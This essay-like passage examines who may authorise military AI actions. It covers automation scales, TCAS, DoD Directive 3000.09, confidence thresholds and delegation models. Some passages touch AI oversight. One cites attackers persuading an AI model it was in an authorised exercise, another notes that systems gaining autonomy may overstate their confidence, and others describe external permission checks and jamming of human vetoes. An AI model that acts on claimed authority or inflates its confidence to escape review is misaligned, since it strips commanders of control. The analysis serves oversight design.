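A failure in any row makes an action unauthorised. An officer who disables the right truck at 06:05 has acted without permission, and so has an officer whose commander had no power to grant it.

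A machine fits badly into the "holder" row and not at all into the last one, although people often talk about giving machines authority. Oktenli (2026), who writes on the governance of autonomous systems, says in an August article that commanders and operators have legal authority and an autonomous weapon doesn't. If the barrier lowers itself, the commander has permitted the use of a machine that acts without further approval, and still has to answer for what it does. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" through which authority passes, which seems to leave no place in the chain for software.

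An order can easily allow a commander to withdraw permission, but withdrawing it in time is hard in practice. If the software can lower the barrier in half a second and a radio call takes 20 seconds, the commander can withdraw permission only for later vehicles. A supplier that can switch off its software can also end an operation that a commander has authorised. Under the White House memorandum, agencies must make sure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable an AI system on which US forces depend.

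### Ten levels of automation

The best-known way to describe the division of work between people and machines comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1978. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, still treat their ten-level scale as a standard example. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in 2000, roughly as follows:

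| Level | What the computer does | At the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A guard watches the road |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every possible response |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | "Lower barrier" or "warning shot" |
| 4 | Suggests one | "Stop by force" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The barrier falls when the officer presses a button |
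| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The barrier falls after ten seconds unless the officer cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The barrier falls and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The officer has to look in the log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | The officer may never hear of it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The officer has no means of intervening |

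The software that displays "stop by force" is at level 4, but that rating doesn't reflect the fact that the same system detects and labels vehicles with no human help. To capture such differences, the 2000 paper graded four functions separately, so a system can be rated highly automated in one and fully manual in another.

| Function | Steps at the checkpoint | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
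| Information acquisition | Detect | High: the camera and software watch the road by themselves |
| Information analysis | Label, identify, assess | Mixed: labelling is automatic, and the screen omits the other two |
| Decision and action selection | Recommend, decide | Level 4: the software suggests one action and the officer chooses |
| Action implementation | Act | Low: soldiers do it |

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to choose a level of automation for each function by considering first how that level would affect the performance of the people involved, and then how reliable the automation was and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, make the compatible point that autonomy in particular functions doesn't make a whole military AI system autonomous.

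The table of four functions covers every step from sensor to action except authorisation, and the ten levels omit it too. At level 5 the computer waits for a person to approve, but the scale does not cover whether that person has the right to do so. The checkpoint's grades would be the same whether the officer had permission to fire or had orders only to watch. The scales are useful for describing who performs each function, but someone has to determine separately who is authorised to perform it.

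### Acting after consent and acting unless vetoed

If nobody answers, a system at level 5 of the scale does nothing because it needs consent, while a system at level 6 goes ahead because it only allows a veto.

Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. The officer reviews 80% of the 100 recommendations in time, is as likely to miss a right one as a wrong one, and correctly judges every one reviewed.

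| | Right actions taken | Right actions missed | Wrong actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only after consent | 72 | 18 | 0 |
| Unless vetoed | 90 | 0 | 2 |

The veto system avoids 18 missed actions but takes two wrong ones, so it does better only if a wrong action is less than nine times as bad as a missed one. If the officer reached only half the recommendations, the figures would be 45 missed and five wrong. The ratio is still nine to one, so a busier officer makes the choice of system matter more but doesn't change which is better. Lowering a barrier by mistake may well be less than nine times as bad as letting an attacker through, but the same can't be said of shooting a farmer. Real officers also make mistakes about the cases they reach, partly through automation bias, the tendency to follow the machine instead of weighing the evidence.

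Human control also depends on the communications link. Most drones and other unmanned systems need a continuous connection to an operator, according to CSIS, and electronic warfare, terrain or distance can cut it. Without the link, a weapon that needs approval for each attack cannot attack, but one that allows only a veto continues operating with nobody able to veto its attacks. An enemy who jams the link therefore removes human supervision from the second kind of weapon without disabling it.

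The same system can use both rules for different actions. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant program with access to someone's calendar. Moving a routine appointment without asking may be fine, but cancelling an important meeting may not be. The assistant is useless if it asks about everything, but it has to ask sometimes, because otherwise it will eventually do something its owner would have forbidden. They add that an assistant with more autonomy should still respect the limits the user has chosen. This should hold even if the assistant has been right about the last fifty appointments.

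### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

A right of veto is of little use to someone who has no time to exercise it. Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who worked on highly automated cars, argued in 2012 that designers should keep the ability, authority, actual control and responsibility of a person or machine consistent with one another.

Suppose the barrier falls three seconds after an alert unless the duty officer cancels. The officer has the authority to cancel and will be held responsible for a crash, but lacks the ability to decide well, because three seconds is too short to look at the road and think. The designers could allow more time, or the commander who chose three seconds could accept responsibility for what happens in that time. Someone can also have the ability without the authority, such as a guard beside the road who can see that the driver is a farmer but isn't allowed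 to cancel.

Flemisch and colleagues thought transitions of control were among the hardest parts to get right. When fog blocks a car's sensors, the car's ability drops at once and control has to pass to the driver. The driver can receive formal authority instantly, but may need several seconds to understand the situation well enough to use it.

### Why confidence cannot confer authority

The officer's orders do not change whether the vehicle is an enemy truck, but permission to fire has to come from some person or institution. Neither follows from the other. The vehicle may be an enemy truck when the officer has orders only to observe. If the orders instead allow fire at any vehicle that ignores a warning, the officer may follow them exactly and kill a farmer whose brakes have failed.

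A confidence score estimates how likely a classification is to be correct. If a well-calibrated score for a truck rises from 87% to 99%, the officer should be more confident in the classification, but the officer's orders do not change.

A commander could write an order that depends on a score, such as "Lower the barrier without asking whenever the score is above 95%." A score of 96% would then meet the condition for lowering the barrier, but the permission would still come from the commander. At a checkpoint where no one had written such a rule, the same score would not authorize anyone to act.

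A better objection is that some actions need nobody's permission. Anyone may pull a child out of the path of a car, and they need little justification beyond being right about the car. The argument therefore covers only actions that require permission, and people can reasonably disagree about which those are. Using force at a checkpoint surely requires permission. Even self-defence, which soldiers may use without asking first, rests on a standing permission in law and orders, and that permission has limits.

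Someone who accepts all this can still say that a more reliable machine *ought* to be given authority. Suppose people make ten bad choices in every 1,000 at some task and a machine makes two, with mistakes of the same kind. Leaving the task to people then leads to eight avoidable mistakes in every 1,000 choices. If those mistakes are deaths, pointing out that nobody has authorized the machine is a poor answer, because the obvious response is that somebody should authorize it.

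I think this reply is right as far as it goes, and it is stronger than the claim it replaces. — 

On this view, reliability is a reason to grant authority but doesn't amount to it. That reason holds only if the machine's actions are reliable under the conditions where it will work. At the checkpoint, a vehicle whose label scored 87% had about a 1% chance of being an enemy truck. A machine's mistakes may also be worse than a person's even when they are rarer.

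### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on an airliner queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon a collision might occur. It first warns the crew of traffic. If the danger continues, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend, usually less than 40 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the units coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. In most airliners, the pilot then flies the manoeuvre by hand.

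On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo Boeing with a crew of two were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two screens, noticed the conflict late.

| Seconds before the collision (approximate) | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
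| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard. The controller didn't know which instructions the crews had received from TCAS.

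Either source of instructions would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it:

| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | They separate | They separate, with less room |
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | Both descend | They separate, with less room |

German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual treated the controller's instructions as the more important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. Seventeen months before the collision, two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb.

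In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

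The Überlingen collision supports the reply, because TCAS gave the right instructions, a controller gave a conflicting one, and regulators responded by giving TCAS instructions priority over controllers'. It also supports the original argument, because TCAS was just as accurate before the rules changed in 2003. Its accuracy gave the Tupolev's crew an excellent reason to climb, but it took the rule change to settle which instruction a crew had to follow.

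The rule is also an example of a complete grant of authority. It specifies an action (the climb or descent shown), a limit (the safety of the aircraft) and an end (the report that the conflict is over), and a pilot remains responsible for flying the aircraft. The level of automation is a poor guide to how much weight the rules give a machine. TCAS is only at level 4 on the ten-level scale, since it suggests one action and a person carries it out, yet pilots have a duty to obey it, while an officer may ignore a level 5 system by not pressing the button.

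Much of the benefit comes from every crew following the same rule. A crew that followed whichever source seemed more convincing would endanger other aircraft, even if its judgement were usually good. TCAS also has an easier task than the checkpoint software, because it needs another aircraft's position but not its allegiance, and most aircraft cooperate by carrying transponders. An unnecessary climb usually does little harm, whereas a mistaken "stop by force" can kill someone. The case for putting TCAS first is therefore strong, but very little of it applies to a machine that chooses whom to shoot.

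### What Directive 3000.09 requires

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from the operator. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform.

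Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. The definition, which *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* quotes, expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. A weapon that fires unless an operator vetoes it is therefore autonomous under US policy, even if it is closely supervised.

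Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the set of targets requires a new review.

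The Department of Defense exempts several groups of weapons from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets. It also exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only equipment as targets. This second exemption makes sense for incoming missiles, because a missile could hit before an operator consents to intercepting it.

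The directive sets out when a weapon system needs extra review but, as Lawfare points out, doesn't ban any particular type of weapon. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through it, either because none had met the conditions or because the Pentagon had granted waivers.

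Senior approval is permission to build or field a kind of weapon, and each attack still needs its own authorisation under the rules of engagement. At the checkpoint, the directive would cover a gun that the software aimed and fired, but not software that only displayed "stop by force". CSIS wants the definition to include software that selects targets and directs force without further human intervention. That change would cover a program that commanded several guns by itself, but still not one that only recommended targets.

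The 2023 text may already be out of date, because the June memorandum set a deadline of 3 September for a new version. There was no clear public sign of a replacement by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it.

Congress may also write some of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would make the existing review a legal requirement and forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also require ways for people to supervise and stop a system, and records of how the system selected its targets. These requirements are an attempt to make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific, since the phrase has never had a clear definition.

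### Checking permissions or building in intent

Two proposals from 2026 start from the same criticism, that the directive requires human judgement without explaining how to ensure it when machines act faster than people can respond.

Burak Oktenli, in a June article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes a separate mechanism that checks whether a system has permission each time it is about to act. The mechanism would sit outside the AI model, ideally anchored in hardware that the model can't control. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a set time and abort if no valid permission arrived. The level of permission required would depend on the stakes. A drone might be allowed to move or collect more sensor data by itself, but need a person's explicit approval for a strike near civilian infrastructure.

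The check should stay outside the model because people can deceive a model about what it has permission to do, and a model that judges its own authority can also be confident and wrong. Oktenli cites a cyberattack on about thirty organisations, disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers persuaded an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise.

At the checkpoint, such a mechanism could confirm that the duty officer had approved the action, that the order covered this road and that it hadn't expired at 06:00. These checks could enforce most of a grant of authority. But they couldn't establish whether the vehicle labelled "military truck" belonged to a farmer, so an action with valid permission would pass every check even if the label was wrong.

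Oktenli also warns that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, and that checking each step separately will miss it. None of the three features he proposes clearly solves this, because a mechanism that weighs the stakes of each action may still judge the actions one at a time. Aborting by default is safer for a strike that can wait, but not for a ship defending itself against a missile seconds away. He also goes too far in saying that any action a machine completes before a human can intervene was in practice taken without authority. If a commander knowingly permitted the machine to act within certain limits, the action was authorized, even though no one was supervising it at the time.

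In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano argue that final approval comes too late. They say that by the time a human is asked to approve a strike, software has already positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving the human few real choices. They would translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights that guide the system throughout. For instance, if a commander cared most about keeping a road open for refugees, that priority would affect which vehicles the software flagged, well before it recommended stopping one.

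Their mathematical model treats the system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), where f is frequency. The low-frequency parts change slowly and represent lasting aims such as the commander's intent, while the high-frequency parts represent reactions to events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part to produce the governed behaviour, S(f). This is more of an analogy than a method so far. The article doesn't explain how to measure the frequency of an intention, and it uses S(f) for the system's actual behaviour in the text but for "supervisory constraints" in the diagram's caption.

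The proposal does address influence, which a check at the end can't affect, but it blurs the difference between influence and authority. Annett and Giordano want authority to be a matter of degree, adjusted for context, confidence and risk, whereas an officer needs to know whether a particular shot is permitted. Weights also work poorly as orders, because a commander can cancel a permission by radio but would struggle to tell which of several thousand weights had led the software to recommend a strike, or to change it in time.

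Built-in intent can shape what the software proposes, while an external check blocks any action that nobody has permitted. If an armed force could use only one, the external check would be the better choice for actions that can wait, because testers can find out whether it works. They can give it an expired order, an approval from the wrong officer or no answer, and see whether it blocks the action.

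## How much certainty an action needs, and whether confidence should decide who acts

An officer with valid permission to fire on a truck still has to judge whether the evidence about it is good enough. That depends on how bad it would be to fire at a harmless truck and how bad it would be to let an attacker through.

### The threshold that costs imply

Suppose that correct choices cost nothing. Let A be the cost of wrongful action, B the cost of wrongful inaction, and p the probability that firing would be right. If the officer fires, the expected cost is (1 − p)A, because there is a 1 − p chance of the first mistake. If the officer holds fire, the expected cost is pB. Firing is therefore the less costly choice when (1 − p)A < pB, which rearranges to

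p > A / (A + B).

| Wrongful action, compared with wrongful inaction | Probability needed to act |
|---|---|
| One-ninth as bad | 10% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 90% |
| 99 times as bad | 99% |
| 999 times as bad | 99.9% |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. Each action has its own ratio, so the same probability that a truck is hostile can be high enough to justify lowering a barrier but far too low to justify aimed fire. If correct choices also carry losses, the formula stays the same, but A becomes the extra loss from acting rather than waiting when the truck is harmless, and B becomes the extra loss from waiting rather than acting when it is hostile.

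In this rule, p is the probability that the action is right, not the software's score. The software scored the officer's truck at 87%, but the probability that firing on it was right was about 1%. Firing therefore makes sense only if wrongly holding fire is more than 99 times as bad as wrongly firing.

*Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999) applies this reasoning to air defence, with four hypothetical sources of evidence: IFF, visual observation, a system that recognises aircraft by their signatures, and a data network. Their readings can combine in 54 ways, which allows about 10¹⁶ rules for when to declare an aircraft hostile. Ralston ranked the combinations by how much more likely each is to come from a hostile aircraft than from a friendly one. This leaves only 55 rules worth considering, and the best one depends on the base rate and how serious each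 kind of error is.

With Ralston's invented figures, the strongest evidence that an aircraft is hostile is no IFF reply and "hostile" from the other three sources. This combination is 270 times as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one. If one aircraft in ten is hostile, the odds that this one is hostile are 270 to 9, a probability of 97%. If one in 100 is hostile, the odds are 270 to 99, a probability of 73%. Both probabilities are below a 99% threshold, even though all four sources agree and the calculation assumes that their errors are independent.

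Ralston's system has five possible declarations, running from "friend" through three grades of "unknown" to "hostile", and in general only "hostile" leads directly to an attack. Operators can use the "unknown" grades for aircraft that warrant more attention but not an attack.

### Looking again

Suppose that the penalty is 9,900 points for firing at a harmless truck, 100 points for letting an attacker through, and half a point for turning a better camera on the truck. Suppose also that the camera always shows in time whether the truck is harmless.

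| Chance that the truck is hostile | Expected cost of firing | Of letting it through | Of looking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,801 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 87% | 1,287 | 87 | 0.5 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 99.9 | 0.5 |

Looking first is best in every row. An officer who can't tell whether a score of 87% means an 87% chance or a 1% chance doesn't have to decide yet, because looking again is best either way. With these penalties, looking is the best choice whenever the chance is between 0.5% and 99.995%. The same score can justify a look without justifying force, because a needless look loses half a point and a needless shot loses 9,900.

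Real second looks are less reliable than this. Another frame from the same camera, labelled by the same software, may well repeat the same mistake. Looking again also becomes more dangerous as the truck gets closer, since an attack could come in the meantime. If the expected harm from looking again rises above 87 points, an officer who is 87% sure should let the truck through. An officer who runs out of time can no longer look again, but the truck is no more likely to be hostile than it was before.

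Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics told a hearing in Washington in September that AI targeting may move too fast for people to check. A system that fast takes away what is often the best of the three options, and its supporters should count that loss against the time it saves.

### What the law presumes in doubt

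The law of war has its own rules for cases of doubt. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, states in article 50(1) that a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If attackers are unsure whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, they must presume that it isn't.

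Neither article states how much doubt is enough. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, show that the drafters discussed the question but did not settle it. The conference adopted neither of two proposals. An Australian amendment would have presumed people to be civilians until their status was "otherwise established". Belgium and Britain proposed a presumption that lasted until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that someone was about to commit a hostile act.

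Later documents mostly make the required certainty depend on the circumstances. Britain's military manual presumes that people are civilians when there is "substantial doubt", but adds that this doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants the standard to reflect the certainty reasonably achievable given the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do. The United States has not joined the treaty. The 2016 edition of its law of war manual denied that the two presumptions bind every state, but forbade attacks on civilians or civilian objects on "merely hypothetical or speculative" grounds.

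The presumption in Article 52(3) protects people only if somebody doubts that the target is military. The article mentions schools by name, but planners who saw the Minab school listed as part of a naval compound may have had no such doubt. A confident label from a decision aid can also keep an officer from doubting.

Article 57 therefore matters at least as much, because it requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military. Schmitt and Schauss argue that this duty continues after the evidence is strong enough to attack, while more than speculative doubt remains. Likewise, in the bottom row of the cost table, the officer is sure enough at 99.9% to prefer firing to inaction, but should still look first. If planners did receive warnings to recheck the old intelligence on Minab, those warnings were surely grounds for more than speculative doubt.

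### A sliding scale of certainty

Schmitt, a professor of international law, and Schauss, a US Army lawyer, think that the required certainty should fall as the value of the target rises. They express this as

V_DE × P_DE > V_UH × P_UH.

V_DE is the value of the effect that the attacker wants, and P_DE is the probability of achieving it. V_UH is the weight of the harm to civilians or civilian objects if the target turns out not to be military, and P_UH is the probability of that harm. The two probabilities break down further:

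- P_DE = P_TI × P_KD × N_KD
- P_UH = P_TM × P_KD

P_TI is the chance that the identification is right, P_TM the chance that it is wrong, and P_KD the chance that the weapon kills or damages what it is aimed at. N_KD measures how closely that death or damage is linked to the effect the attacker wants.

If the weapon is equally likely to kill whoever is there, P_KD cancels out. Since P_TM is 1 − P_TI, the condition becomes

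P_TI > V_UH / (V_UH + N_KD × V_DE).

When N_KD is 1, this is the cost threshold again, with V_UH as the cost of wrongful action and V_DE as the cost of wrongful inaction. Suppose that the harm of killing a civilian by mistake counts as 10:

| Suspected target | Value of the effect | Link to the effect | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commander whom nobody can replace | 30 | 1 | 25% |
| A commander with a fairly good deputy | 30 | 0.5 | 40% |
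| A low-level fighter | 2 | 1 | 83% |

These values are invented, but the first row shows that the formula can allow an attacker to fire at someone who is three times as likely to be a civilian as to be the commander. It is hard to see how anyone could do that without the "doubt" in article 50. Schmitt and Schauss deliberately set no threshold and require only that the evidence be more than speculation.

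Two law professors, Geoffrey Corn and Adil Haque, have proposed rival scales for how certain an attacker must be. Corn borrows standards from American search law. "Reasonable suspicion" would be enough for enemy soldiers and equipment, "probable cause" for objects that are normally civilian, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who are taking part in the fighting. Haque sets a higher minimum. An attacker must always have a reasonable belief, supported by evidence that clearly outweighs the evidence for the person's innocence, and must be even more certain when sparing the target would do little harm. He argues that killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop someone who may kill one.

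Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque brings in ideas from outside the law. But his minimum level of certainty still seems closer to article 50 than theirs, because a target's importance is a reason to accept doubt but does not remove it.

A broader objection is that lives and military gain have no common unit. Delegates raised it in the 1970s against the related rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Some feared that attackers could always claim enough advantage to justify the deaths. Schmitt and Schauss call these concerns fair. Their formula for certainty has the same weakness, because nobody knows how to weigh farmers' lives against the disruption of a radio network.

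Supporters of the formula can reply that officers must choose anyway, and that any choice implies a ratio between the harms of the two possible errors. An officer who fires when 80% sure is treating a wrongful shot as less than four times as bad as a missed attacker. Writing the ratio down at least lets others dispute it. This reply works if people use the formula to examine their reasoning, but it doesn't help them find the right ratio.

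Schmitt and Schauss also warn against using their formulas to "reduce targeting decisions to mechanical deterministic calculations". They say it is impossible to express the value of an attack's effect mathematically, but software that decided by this formula would need a number for every term.

### Letting the score decide who acts

Under delegation by confidence, a machine acts alone when its confidence score is above a threshold and otherwise refers the case to a person. The right threshold depends on how often the person would be wrong and how much harm the delay would do. Suppose a mistake loses 1,000 points, the delay from asking loses 5, and the person is wrong 1% of the time, which loses another 10 on average. Asking then loses an average of 15 points, so the machine should act alone only if its chance of error is below 1.5%. If the delay lost 40 points instead, the limit would rise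 to 5%. Time pressure is therefore a reason to delegate more to the machine, provided that its scores are accurate.

The idea of letting confidence decide who acts predates current AI. *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (2015) describes a system that blends an operator's commands with a machine's and gives the machine more control as its probability of failure falls. The system conveys the machine's confidence to the operator as a force felt through the controls. *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019), a survey, considers both confidence and the consequences of a decision, and suggests using machines when confidence is high and little is at stake.

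### A fuzzy-logic controller for targeting

*Expediting the targeting process responsibly using artificial intelligence* (Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, 2022), a paper from the US Army War College, proposes using the confidence score to decide how many checks people make before a strike. It predicts that a war between major powers would produce thousands of targets a day and that analysts would become a bottleneck. That worry is reasonable, because reviewing 3,000 detections at two minutes each would take an analyst 100 hours.

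Their controller has two inputs, each from 0 to 100: the classifier's confidence in a detection and the commander's tolerance of risk, which is set with something like a volume knob. Fuzzy logic lets a value belong partly to two categories. In their example, a risk tolerance of 33 is half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 is half "moderate" and half "high". The controller has nine rules, one of which is that low confidence and low tolerance require maximum human involvement. Four of the nine apply in the example, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The controller averages their outputs, with 0 for minimum involvement, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum. If both inputs count equally in the rules, the result is 0.5.

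| Result | Involvement | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Minimum | The final validation and authorisation |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | Moderate | The final step, and any earlier result that misses a strict threshold for confidence or risk |
| Above 0.75 | Maximum | Every stage |

A person authorises every strike, whatever the confidence score. The score determines how much anyone has checked before the request for authorisation arrives. Lowrance and colleagues left testing to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the controller saves time or prevents mistakes.

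The design also has two weaknesses. The minor one is that the controller smooths the boundaries between its input categories but then reintroduces sharp ones at 0.25 and 0.75. The more serious one is that it treats the classifier's softmax output as the probability that a target is present. Lowrance and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on exposed targets in summer may make mistakes on half-hidden ones in winter. If its scores stay high in those conditions, the controller will reduce the number of human checks when more are needed.

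### Authority that shrinks outside tested conditions

Oktenli's *Military AI* also uses the example of an 87% score, which looks the same on the screen whether or not testers validated the system for the situation at hand. He wants every score to come with the range of conditions for which it is valid and to show whether the present case falls within them. When it doesn't, or when calibrated confidence is too low for the stakes, he thinks the machine's authority to act alone should shrink automatically and a person should take over.

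Armed forces could write this into contracts and audit it, which they can't do with an instruction to trust machines the right amount. The defence authorisation act for 2026 might help because, according to Oktenli, it directs the Pentagon to develop standard frameworks for assessing models.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents (2026)* shows how the permissions could work for AI agents in general. It separates an agent's standing authority, which depends on current evidence that the agent is safe, from approval of each request. An agent might have standing authority to place orders of up to $10,000, but each order still needs its own approval. If the evidence weakens, the limit can fall without a rewrite of the agent's other permissions.

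*Military AI* is an opinion article and reports no test. Another Oktenli paper, *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, lists 13 "validated simulations" and has "physical validation" in its title, but it also says that no system in service adjusts authority this way. Simulations can show that authority shrinks when the software detects unfamiliar conditions, but they are much weaker evidence that it will detect those conditions in the field.

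*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) notes that a system may struggle to recognise when it is nearing the edge of its intended conditions. It calls the validation of those conditions an open research question and suggests a safety margin around them. At the checkpoint, a clock can show when it is night and a visibility sensor can detect fog, both without relying on the classifier. But neither check would flag a combine harvester on a sunny afternoon, even if the classifier had not been trained to recognise one.

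### A Bayesian model of delegation

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, bases the machine's share of a decision on evidence about its performance, not on the confidence it reports. The application is investment. An organisation has a recommendation from an AI and another from an established method, and it blends them:

action = α × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (established recommendation).

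If the AI recommends putting 80% of a fund into shares, the established method recommends 40%, and α is 0.25, the fund puts in 50%. The model chooses α by weighing expected returns against several penalties, including one for relying on the AI when "Belief-at-Risk" is high. This measure is

BaR = H × (1 + D) × C,

where H is how uncertain the model is about the state of the market, D is how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and C is the expected loss. Multiplying the terms has an odd result. If the model is certain that a crash is under way, H is zero, so BaR is zero too, and other penalties have to restrain the AI.

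Dixon compared the model with five simpler rules in simulated markets, running 100 simulations for each kind of AI. The rules included a confidence threshold, a "shrinkage" rule that moves decisions towards the established method, and one based on SR 11-7, American bank regulators' guidance on model risk. The score rises with useful reliance on the AI and falls with risky reliance.

| Quality of the AI | Best rule | Score | Runner-up | Score |
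|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistently poor | Shrinkage | −0.0016 | Dixon's model | −0.0022 |
| Fragile | Dixon's model | 0.0482 | SR 11-7 style | 0.0389 |
| Improving | Dixon's model | 0.0557 | SR 11-7 style | 0.0077 |
| High | Dixon's model | 0.0472 | SR 11-7 style | −0.0042 |

The comparison favours Dixon's model because the score measures much the same things that the model is designed to maximise. On risk-adjusted investment returns, the model's average rank was 3.00, the same as the confidence threshold's.

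The return figures are more informative. In 500 simulations of an AI that fails partway through, following it blindly lost 2.5% a year, while the model gained 5.6% and ignoring the AI gained 5.3%. When the AI was excellent, following it earned 8.9%, the model 6.1% and the established method 4.7%. So the model protected well against a bad AI but gave up most of the benefit of a good one.

Dixon also proves that changing only the AI's reported confidence doesn't change its share of the decision, and the simulations showed no change. This is by design, because the sum that the model maximises doesn't include the reported figure. But it does include the AI's probabilities for each state of the market. If these are overconfident, they can make the model falsely certain, which lowers H and with it the penalty for relying on the AI. Overconfidence can therefore still affect the AI's share, although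 a record of the AI's past reliability may catch some of it.

Dixon repeated the main tests on historical market data with stored AI outputs, and says that a live system still needs testing. Going from markets to a checkpoint is a much larger step than going from historical data to a live market. A fund can follow an AI's recommendation in part, but an officer deciding whether to fire has no partial option. Traders also find out every day whether a forecast was right, while officers at a checkpoint may never learn who was in a truck.

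### Which objections survive

All these schemes have trouble with unfamiliar cases, because no person reviews a case with a high score. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 vehicles are of types on the checkpoint software's list and 50 are not, and that the software acts without review when its confidence is above 95%. If 600 of the listed vehicles score above that threshold and 2% of their labels are wrong, there are 12 mistakes. If 25 of the unlisted vehicles also score above it, all 25 labels are wrong. Unlisted vehicles are then 5% of the total but account for about two-thirds of the mistakes in cases that nobody reviews.

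Supporters can reply by proposing Oktenli's limits on conditions or random checks of high-scoring cases. Lowrance and colleagues already want analysts to spot-check sensor data for targets that the software has missed. Similar checks would expose the harvesters, but only after the machine had acted on some of them. That may be acceptable for a barrier, which the officer can raise again.

Another objection is that whoever sets the threshold has already made the decision. Under the cost rule, setting a 95% threshold for lowering the barrier amounts to judging a wrongful lowering 19 times as bad as a missed one for every vehicle, including an ambulance. In the fuzzy-logic scheme, the commander turns the knob, but a designer has already decided what a setting of 33 does.

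A threshold decides cases in advance, but so do standing orders and the rule that pilots must follow TCAS. Deciding in advance can be an advantage, since a commander with a week to think may choose better than an officer with half a minute. The objection to deciding in advance still supports requiring that whoever sets the threshold be entitled to grant authority to act, understand the ratio the threshold implies and answer for the results. It also counts against using one threshold where the stakes vary widely from case to case.

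A system that gains from acting alone may also overstate its confidence, as *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows in general terms. A good remedy is to take the confidence score from a separate evaluator that gains nothing when the system acts alone.

The best reply to all three objections is to let scores reduce a machine's authority but never extend it. The machine would refer a case to a person if the score was low or the setting unfamiliar, and a high score would give it no authority beyond what a commander had already granted. A falsely high score could still lead to harm within those limits, so they have to be narrow enough for such mistakes to be tolerable.

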